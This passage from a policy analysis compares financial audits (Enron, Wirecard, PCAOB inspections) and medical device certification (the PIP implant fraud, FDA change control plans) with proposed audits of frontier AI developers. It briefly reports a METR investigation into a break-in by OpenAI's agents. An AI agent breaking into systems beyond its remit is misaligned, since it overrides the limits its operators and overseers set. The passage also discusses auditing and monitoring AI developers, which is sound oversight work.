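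Carl Bass belonged to the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He objected to some of Enron's methods, but the Houston team overrode him. In March 2001, Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. The 3% rule was too lenient, and Enron hid some facts from its auditors, but the failure was mainly one of independence, because Andersen had an expert who saw part of the problem and Enron could get him removed.

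Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse left only four very large accounting firms, so regulators have a good reason not to destroy another. AI developers have even fewer auditors to choose from, so a regulator's threat to close one might not be believable.

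### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second Andersen client, WorldCom, admitted to a larger accounting fraud.

| Weakness | What the Act did |
|---|---|
| Auditors sold consulting to the companies they audited | Banned most kinds of consulting for audit clients |
| Managers could choose and reward the auditor | Made independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor |
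| The same partner could run an audit for many years | Made lead partners rotate off after five years |
| Executives could claim not to know what was in the accounts | Made the chief executive and finance chief certify them personally |
| Internal controls got little outside attention | Made managers assess the controls each year and, at larger companies, made the auditor give an opinion on them |
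| Audit firms reviewed each other | Created the PCAOB to register, inspect and discipline them |

The old peer review system had a poor record by then. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report around the time Enron collapsed. The White House accord on AI may rely on a similar system, if President Trump was right that the companies will be "policing each other".

The Act still had companies pay their auditors, but moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors. AI developers could make the same change without waiting for a law. CFO Dive notes that a levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so it doesn't depend on fees negotiated with auditors.

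### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX, Germany's index of leading shares, in 2018. EY had audited it for about a decade and approved its accounts for every year through 2018. Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from business that partner companies supposedly handled in Asia, and a trustee supposedly held the proceeds in bank accounts.

In June 2020, EY refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the balance sheet, existed. Two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing they held the money were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June.

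For three years, according to the Financial Times, EY didn't ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion to confirm the balance directly. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. International auditing standards required auditors to keep control of requests for outside confirmation because a client might forge the reply. Martin Wambach, an auditor who examined EY's work for a German parliamentary inquiry, found that EY had missed warning signs and relied on management's assurances. EY maintained that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving many parties. That is true, but a direct request to the bank is meant to catch this kind of fraud.

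The Financial Times had already published a whistleblower's allegations about Wirecard's accounting in early 2019, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. Wirecard then hired KPMG to investigate these specific allegations. After months of work, KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify the money in the trustee's accounts, a problem EY had let pass for years.

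Germany had had a public audit inspector, APAS, since 2016, so having an inspector was no guarantee either. In 2023, APAS fined EY €500,000, barred it from taking on new audits of listed and other "public interest" companies for two years, and fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The firm's fine was less than 0.03% of the missing money, so the ban was presumably the heavier penalty. German law also capped an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence when auditing a listed company at €4 million until 2021, when parliament raised the cap to €16 million.

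### How a PCAOB inspection works

The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) puts the number of registered audit firms at more than 1,600 worldwide. Under its rules, which the PCAOB's *Inspection Procedures* summarises, inspectors visit a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. An inspection goes roughly like this:

1. The inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which areas within each audit. They pick most of them for risk and some at random.
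2. They read the auditors' working papers for those areas and interview the people who did the work.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still think there is a problem, they put it to the firm in writing.
4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to contest it. After the board approves a final version, the firm may ask the SEC to review the findings.
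5. The PCAOB publishes the report, but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for 12 months. It publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

The firm must not know in advance which audits the inspectors will pick. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), from an audit industry body, explains that firms cannot influence the choice. But between 2015 and 2017, some senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections through former PCAOB employees the firm had hired, and used the lists to improve the files that inspectors were about to read. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams.

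PCAOB inspectors mostly check the auditor's evidence rather than the company's accounts. For example, they would look for the bank's letter in the auditor's file, but wouldn't normally write to the bank themselves. The college teams in the Gujarat experiment measured the pollution again, which tests more directly whether the auditor was right.

### What the deficiency rates mean

The PCAOB's most serious findings appear in Part I.A of its reports. They cover audits where it believes the firm hadn't obtained enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a finding at the six largest firms:

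| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms inspected, the audit deficiency rate rose from 29% in the 2020 inspections to 46% in the 2023 inspections, then fell to 39% in the 2024 inspections, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025).

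A deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor who never checked the inventory may still be right that it was there. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, and auditors who gather too little evidence are less likely to find them.

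The rates also aren't representative of a firm's typical audit, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the risky ones. They aren't a reliable way to rank the firms either. In 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits at EY and 8 of 64 at KPMG, and even if both samples had been random, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The fall in the Big Four's combined rate is too large to be luck, but it could reflect a change in the audits or in the inspections. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one between 2024 and 2025 about once in 14,000 times. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would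 have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%.

Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings the inspectors had proposed. He notes that the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. He concedes that he is speculating about a confidential process. The rate could also have fallen because the inspectors selected different audits. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, so an AI audit inspector should publish how it selects audits and how many draft findings it later drops.

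Other countries haven't seen the same improvement. Audit regulators worldwide reported findings in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The regulators' samples and definitions differ, so the increase is only weak evidence against the American figures.

### Evidence that inspection improves audits

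Deficiency rates can't show whether inspection works because they depend on how strict the inspectors are, so researchers have looked for outcomes that inspectors don't decide. Foreign companies listed in the United States must meet American requirements wherever their auditor is based, but for years the PCAOB could inspect the auditors of only some of them, because some governments refused to allow inspections on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this difference to study the effect of inspection.

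Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than the others to warn that a company might not survive, and they reported serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls more often. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. These differences suggest stricter audits. Countries that barred the PCAOB may differ in other ways, and a warning about a company's survival can be overcautious, but these objections don't easily explain all three differences.

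*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) examines how investors responded to public inspection of auditors. Inspection began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's profit figures once its auditor had come under the new oversight, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The share-price reaction measures investors' trust in the figures rather than the figures' accuracy, although investors had a financial incentive to judge that accuracy correctly.

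Inspection may also work by driving out bad auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies after the Act. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from their new auditor that they might not survive. In AI, driving out many firms would probably leave too few auditors, at least in the early years.

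These studies support inspecting AI auditors, but they measure the effect of inspection in a profession that already had criteria and methods. An inspector can tell whether an accountant confirmed a bank balance, but would find it much harder to decide whether an AI auditor had tried enough attacks on a model.

### Who finds fraud

External auditors are rarely the first to find a fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips first revealed 43% of them, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audit first revealed about 3%, although 83% of the victim organisations had their financial statements externally audited.

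The 3% figure makes auditors look worse than they are. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small to be material at most large companies, so an auditor could miss a fraud of that size and still be right about the accounts. Only 6% of cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud that auditors most need to catch. The frauds that external auditors did find tended to be larger than average. Audits may also deter some frauds, which would not appear in the survey. The cases came from fraud examiners who chose to submit them, so they aren't a random sample.

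Even so, audits are a poor substitute for people willing to report fraud. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Organisations that used surprise audits had half the median loss of those that didn't, and caught frauds in 8 months rather than 16. This may be because well-run organisations are more likely to use surprise audits, but it is consistent with the results of the Gujarat experiment, which used unannounced visits.

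### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it, but it now has less money and new leadership. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have transferred the PCAOB's duties to the SEC, as Accounting Today reported in *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*. The Senate removed the provision.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its standards and budget, so it could reshape the board without Congress. Kramer writes that the SEC replaced all but one of the members. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), the PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and the chair's pay fell by 52%. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still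 approve. That would be about 12% less than in 2025.

In August 2026, the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It had earlier proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, Law360 reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. A new quality control standard takes effect on 15 December.

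The board also wants its inspections to focus more on firms' systems of quality control. This has some merit, because a good system affects every audit, while inspecting one file mainly affects that file. But a firm with a well-designed system can still fail to confirm a client's balance with the bank. If inspectors open fewer files, the PCAOB will become more like the accreditation bodies that check a certifier's procedures, and less able to notice when a particular opinion had no evidence to support it.

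Defenders of the changes can argue that a leaner inspector might do the job as well for less money. Reuters' *Wall Street accounting watchdog sees 9% funding cut 2026, SEC says* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that fiscal discipline and effective regulation go together. It is too early to tell whether this is true here, because accounting frauds often take years to discover. People designing an inspector for AI auditors should still notice how much depends on who appoints its board. Because of the levy, the PCAOB did not have to rely on auditors for money, but the SEC still controls how much it can spend.

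### Accounts, records and future behaviour

Financial audit methods suit questions about what an AI developer has done, such as whether Norvale tested each release and controlled access to its model weights. A named executive could certify the answers. But these methods depend on records that staff make as they do the work. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and truly independent verification, oversight of AI begins too late.

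An auditor can check some of a developer's claims with outsiders, as it can a bank balance. If Norvale rents its computing power, the auditor can ask the cloud company how much it supplied and compare the answer with the compute Norvale reports for its training runs. If Norvale says METR tested a model in March, the auditor can ask METR. An AI auditor who accepted Norvale's own screenshots instead would repeat EY's mistake.

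No record held outside the company can show an auditor what an AI model will do next month. Financial auditors also have to judge some claims about the future, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills, and they find this difficult. Ho and Flook report that poor testing of estimates was among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025. But financial auditors can start from the company's past bad debts, and within a year or two the unpaid bills show how accurate the estimate was.

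An auditor of a new model has a much shorter history to work from, mostly about other models. Records of real use would eventually help show whether the auditor was right about ordinary failures. But if the auditor estimated the risk of a rare catastrophe, an inspector reviewing the file could confirm only that the auditor did the agreed work, not that the estimate was close to correct.

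## Medical devices: private certifiers and products that change after approval

The EU leaves most checks on medical devices to private certifiers, which manufacturers choose and pay. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the riskier devices itself. The European system failed badly with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while its certifier kept approving its quality system. Device regulators have also had to decide how much a company may change AI software after approval, and AI auditors will have to do the same.

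### Two routes to market

Suppose a company has trained software to flag suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, so that a radiologist reads those images first.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the risk | The company applies the EU's rules and probably arrives at class IIb, the second highest of four | FDA rules put this kind of software in class II, the middle of three |
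| Gather evidence | A technical file with the design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evaluation | Test results and a comparison with a similar device already on the market |
| Outside review | A notified body, hired by the company, reviews the file and audits the quality system | FDA staff review the submission |
| Permission | The notified body issues a certificate for up to five years, and the company applies the CE mark | The FDA sends a clearance letter with no expiry date |
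| Later checks | The notified body audits the company every year | The FDA may inspect the company |

The American route in the table is 510(k) clearance, which most AI devices take. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, so the FDA doesn't assess from scratch whether the device benefits patients. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, need premarket approval instead. The company must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and the FDA normally inspects the factory before approving the device.

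The FDA charges companies for reviews, but a company that dislikes its reviewers can't hire others. Notified bodies compete for clients, so they have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat.

Both systems rely on two international standards. ISO 13485 covers a device maker's quality system, including how it controls designs, chooses suppliers and handles complaints. FDA rules have included most of it since February 2026. ISO 14971 covers risk management. Under it, the maker lists the ways its device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and revises its estimates once the device is in use.

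For the X-ray software, one risk is a missed collapsed lung. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 X-rays show one and the software misses 8 of them. A radiologist still reads those images, but later, and the delay seriously harms 1 patient in 20:

risk of serious harm = 8/10,000 × 1/20 = 4 in 100,000 X-rays

ISO 14971 doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own limit and has to justify it, but a device maker must also give a notified body or the FDA evidence about the product itself.

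### One audit for five regulators

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one quality audit serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, which can spare a company that sells in several of these countries a separate audit for each. An auditing organisation checks the company against ISO 13485 and the extra requirements of each country where it sells, over a three-year cycle. The organisation grades each problem on a common scale, and must tell the regulators within five working days if it finds fraud or a threat to public health.

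The regulators jointly assess the auditing organisations and watch some of their audits. Canada requires manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices to take part, and the FDA accepts the audit reports in place of its routine inspections. Each country still decides whether to allow a device on its market.

A similar shared audit could help AI developers if Illinois, the EU and other governments all come to require audits, and it would save scarce auditors' time. But the five device regulators could build on a common standard, and governments don't yet have one for frontier AI. If the single auditor missed a problem, every government relying on the audit would miss it too.

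### How PIP deceived its certifier

Officially, PIP filled its implants with a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, NuSil. The Reuters article *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) cites police records in which PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that about 75% of the company's implants contained an unapproved gel of his own. PIP made this gel from cheaper ingredients, including industrial silicone. It cost about €5 a litre, compared with €35 for NuSil's, which saved €9.90 on an average implant.

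PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. The EU directive then in force required it to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file and check periodically that PIP was still following the approved system, as Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. The design file named the approved gel, and PIP had the procedures and records that auditors expect.

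TÜV announced its visits ten days ahead. Before each one, PIP's workers cleared away the unapproved materials and prepared a doctored set of documents. Staff discussed these preparations only in person. TÜV made 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010 without discovering the fraud, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and it never tested the implants. Testing the gel in a few finished implants could have exposed the fraud even if the documents looked correct.

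TÜV had passed the factory only weeks before the French regulator visited in March 2010. The visit followed a surgeon's reports of ruptures and anonymously sent photographs of empty containers. The regulator gave five days' notice, and its inspectors saw nothing wrong on the first day. The next morning, they went to the production site without telling PIP and found six discarded containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall.

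PIP sold nearly a million of the defective implants between 2001 and 2010, affecting an estimated 400,000 women, most of them in Latin America. More than half of the about 30,000 women in France with PIP implants had them removed. By 2015, French health authorities had recorded problems such as leaks, infections or inflammation in 7,500 women.

### Clues in the purchase records

TÜV might have caught the fraud without opening an implant, by comparing PIP's gel purchases with its production. French investigators estimated that the cheaper gel saved PIP nearly €1.2 million in 2009. At a saving of €9.90 per implant, that is about 121,000 implants. An average implant held a third of a litre, so PIP should have bought about 40,000 litres less NuSil gel that year than its production required.

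In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld findings that TÜV's auditors had access to records showing that, from 2002, PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the implants it made, and that in 2004 it bought none. TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production went beyond a normal audit. PIP also bought seven other NuSil gels, so the auditors would have had to separate the orders and allow for stock and cancellations. The comparison would have taken some work, but a year with no purchases of the main ingredient should have prompted the auditors to make it.

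The auditors had other warnings. They repeatedly found serious problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, and they couldn't check one complaints database. The Cour de cassation faulted auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary for playing down such problems, for recommending that PIP keep its certificate, and for becoming increasingly close to the company. Two of them had also managed the financial side of the relationship with PIP.

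TÜV argued more convincingly that complaint figures alone would not have revealed the fraud. It cited a French government report that PIP's implants had ruptured at about the same rate as other brands until 2007.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judgment also held that a notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

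Schmitt lost. Germany's highest civil court found that, on the facts she had submitted, TÜV had no reason to know about the fraud before she received her implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that this result is a problem because a notified body has to investigate further only if it sees a warning sign, and it is unlikely to see one during a visit the company has prepared for.

French courts eventually reached the opposite conclusion. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the ruling in 2015. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018 because the appeal judges hadn't considered whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the gel shortfall.

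In a different case, the same appeal court found TÜV liable and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents didn't prove that the women had the model TÜV had certified. Three months later, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV liable, but only from September 2006.

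The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. It rejected the 2006 starting date because the gel purchases had been suspicious for years by then, and sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon. Some women have received larger sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports an average award of €16,555 for a group of 13 women.

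It is unclear whether a surprise inspection would have exposed the fraud. According to a 2012 French government report, the fraud was so sophisticated that even an unannounced inspection might have missed it. The Paris judges were confident that one would have caught it, because PIP hid the industrial gel only when it expected auditors. The 2010 inspection supports the judges' view, although those inspectors knew what to look for.

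### The stricter rules

The EU replaced the old directive with Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Several of its rules respond directly to what went wrong at PIP:

- Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices from production.
- For the highest-risk devices, the yearly audit must include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought or made match the number of finished devices.
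- As a general rule, a lead auditor may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years.
- Before a country can designate a notified body, experts from the European Commission and other member states must join in assessing it.

The rule on quantities is the most specific response, and it would have caught PIP if the auditors had applied it competently. The minimum for unannounced visits is weaker. If a notified body makes one visit at a random time in each five-year period, a two-year fraud has at most a 40% chance of coinciding with a visit.

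### Shortages and the 2025 proposal

Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the new regulation, and many either dropped out or took years to requalify. Manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for decades. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Some stopped making less profitable products, and hospitals worried about losing devices for children and for rare conditions.

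According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, the EU repeatedly postponed the deadlines for older devices because the notified bodies couldn't keep up. Most certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. Manufacturers that meet certain conditions now have until the end of 2027 to move riskier devices to the new rules, and until the end of 2028 for the rest. More than 15 years after the PIP scandal, some patients will therefore still receive devices approved under the old rules.

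On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. An evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. According to a UK government memorandum, the evaluation also indicated that the regulation was improving safety and transparency.

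The proposal would set time limits for conformity assessments (Baker McKenzie, 2025). It would also replace the general five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. This would free up staff, but companies would no longer have to obtain a new certificate every few years. Medical Device Network reports that another change would take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk category and leave the AI in them to be regulated under device law.

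As of March 2026, the proposal was not yet law. The Parliament and the Council of the EU must both agree to it first. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) describes separate draft rules, which the Commission can adopt more quickly, on how notified bodies carry out their work.

Governments planning AI audits could easily repeat the EU's mistake of raising the standard for certifiers and making every manufacturer reapply at about the same time. Illinois has avoided part of this problem because its law covers only a few companies, but also because it sets no approval process for auditors.

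### Software that changes after clearance

A device company ordinarily needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which developers can improve by retraining it on new data several times a year. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company doesn't need to apply again for later changes that follow the plan.

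Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose the FDA cleared the X-ray software for adults and for scanners from two manufacturers. The plan lets the company retrain it for a third manufacturer's scanners if the new version passes a test on 300 fresh images of collapsed lungs, including 60 from the new scanners. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its overall detection rate must be at least 90%, and it must detect at least 85% on each make of scanner. The plan sets a similar limit on false alarms.

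The retrained version detects 285 of the 300, or 95%, with a confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. On the new scanners it detects 54 of 60, or 90%. If it also stays within the limit on false alarms, the company can release it, update the instructions and keep the test records for the FDA to inspect. If it had detected only 45 of the 60, or 75%, the company could not have released it under the plan, even though the plan allows this type of change.

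If the company wanted hospitals to use the software on children, it would need a new FDA review because the plan covers only adults. This would be true even if the software detected 99% of collapsed lungs in children. The company would also need a new review before hospitals could use the software to rule out a collapsed lung without a radiologist, because that changes what the device is for.

The FDA sets the conditions in advance, but the company runs the later tests itself. The company could test 20 retrained versions on the same images and release the one with the best score, which would probably score lower on new patients. Requiring fresh images for each attempt helps, though an inspector would still need to check how many attempts the company made. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider specified in its original conformity assessment.

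### Recalls of AI devices

A change control plan assumes that the original device worked, and the evidence for that is often limited. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were associated with 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

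Devices with no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, the paper's lead author, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. The 510(k) route generally doesn't require companies to test a device prospectively on patients. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* advises health care leaders to pay closer attention to this.

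The link between missing validation and recalls is plausible but uncertain. In a separate analysis of 903 AI devices, 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 39% higher than those with published studies. But with so few recalls, the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so the data can't show whether the rates differ.

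The FDA also counts corrections such as software fixes as recalls, so a recalled device may not have hurt anyone or left the market. Hospitals are more likely to notice faults in popular devices, and a rarely used device may have no recalls because nobody has found its errors. An early recall may show that the company was monitoring its product well. Still, when measurement errors turn up within months of clearance, better testing beforehand would probably have caught some of them.

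### Models with no single intended use

Almost every step in device regulation depends on a device's intended use, which determines its risk class, which patients should be in the tests, which harms the company must consider and which changes need a new review. A general-purpose model can read an X-ray report, write software and advise a user about chest pain. The FDA generally wouldn't treat such a model as a medical device unless its developer promoted it for a medical purpose, even if many people asked it about their symptoms.

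An AI auditor could still borrow the idea of a change control plan for particular risks. Norvale and its auditor could agree that the company may retrain its coding model without a new audit if the retrained model gives usable help with no more than 0.1% of a fresh set of disguised hacking requests. Letting the model run code on customers' computers would require a new audit.

But such a plan covers only the abilities someone thought to list. The X-ray software won't learn to write attack code from another scanner's images, but a general-purpose model retrained to be better at chemistry could also become more useful to someone building a weapon. Norvale's plan would need tests for a wide range of dangerous abilities after every substantial update, even one meant to improve something harmless.

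The rules that followed PIP are easier to apply to AI. Auditors could open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, send test requests and compare the answers with those from the version they audited. This would be like testing implants from the production line, and could reveal whether customers were getting a different model or weaker safeguards.

Companies that build products on someone else's model also depend on its provider. ISO 13485 calls for device makers to control their suppliers and, where applicable, to have a written agreement that suppliers will give notice before changing what they supply. Davis and colleagues note that a few providers now supply general-purpose models for millions of products, and that the makers of those products may be responsible for failures even though they have little control over the model. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company,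 lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A hospital supplier in that position would have to find another model and validate its product again.

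## What an audit report sets in motion, and how soon it goes out of date

In the EU, a company that loses its notified body's certificate can no longer sell the medical device that the certificate covered. An AI auditor's report has no such effect in Illinois. The developer must publish a redacted copy, but it doesn't have to fix what the auditor found, and the report doesn't give anyone the power to delay a release. By the time the public can read the report, the developer may have replaced the models it describes.

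### After the auditor signs

Suppose Norvale's framework commits it to testing each frontier model for cyberattack skills before release, and it releases five models in 2028. In March 2029, the auditor reports that Norvale released the third model without the test. The auditor must describe and explain this deviation if it is material, and then gives the report to Norvale. The Illinois Act does not require the auditor to alert the state, whereas auditors in the Medical Device Single Audit Program must tell regulators about a threat to public health within five working days.

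Norvale may redact technical details that would help an attacker, but it would struggle to justify hiding the fact that it skipped a test. The Attorney General receives the same redacted copy as the public. Norvale must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if there is a lawsuit. The state might learn the details sooner from an employee. Illinois law protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and tell the Attorney General. These employees are among the most likely to have read the full report.

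Someone who has read both versions could also tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR did this after investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. It stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text (reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators should publicly assess a developer's redactions, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. Illinois could add this assessment to the auditor's duties at very little cost.

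The Illinois penalties apply to some of the things an audit might reveal, but not to a bad report as such:

| What happens | Can the Attorney General seek a penalty? |
|---|---|
| Norvale never hires an auditor | Yes, for the missing audit |
| The auditor finds that Norvale broke its framework | Yes, for the breach, which the Attorney General must prove in court |
| The auditor finds weak controls but no breach | No |
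| Norvale ignores the auditor's recommendations | Not for that alone |
| Norvale falsely announces that it complied | Yes, if the statement was materially misleading, unless Norvale made it reasonably and in good faith |

A developer that expected a damaging report might be better off financially if it skipped the audit. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, and without an audit the Attorney General would have no report to use. Bad publicity would deter most developers, but the legislature could remove the financial incentive by making the penalty for a missing audit much larger than the penalty for a first violation.

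Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. The Act wouldn't require Norvale to publish the results, so it could fix problems privately. A trial audit would be a sensible use of 2027, although the public wouldn't learn the results.

### Who has to fix the problem

The fourth layer of the White House accord is an independent committee of the board of directors, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The committee receives reports from the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. With enough authority, it could tell managers to hold back a model until they had run the missing test.

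But the committee is part of the company, and the accord is voluntary. Stan reports that the six companies aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 and have promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the same date. They are due to hire auditors a month earlier, possibly before those standards exist. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

Illinois therefore requires publicity but not repairs, and the accord's promise of repairs doesn't extend to making anything public. A better rule would require the board committee to publish a response to each material finding, with a date for the repair or a reason for not making one. The next auditor could then check whether the company had made the repairs it promised.

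Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for a stronger rule in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes. He compared frontier models to aircraft and said government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. Under a draft federal bill from the same month, the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would check large developers twice a year. A federal centre would review the results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General. This public body would receive the findings without the developer's redactions, but a referral is much slower than an order grounding an aircraft.

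### What a pass is worth in court

If criminals used Norvale's model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued Norvale, the hospital would normally have to prove that Norvale failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. A safe harbour rule protects a company from some or all liability if it has met a stated condition, such as passing an audit.

California considered something like this in SB 813. A Senate floor analysis from January 2026 describes a version of the bill under which IVOs, the state's designated auditors, would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer qualified. The analysis's cost estimate, apparently written for an earlier version, mentions a "rebuttable presumption" for those who met certain requirements. Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court would assume that a certified developer had been careful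 until the hospital proved otherwise. The hospital might have to do so without ever having seen the audit evidence.

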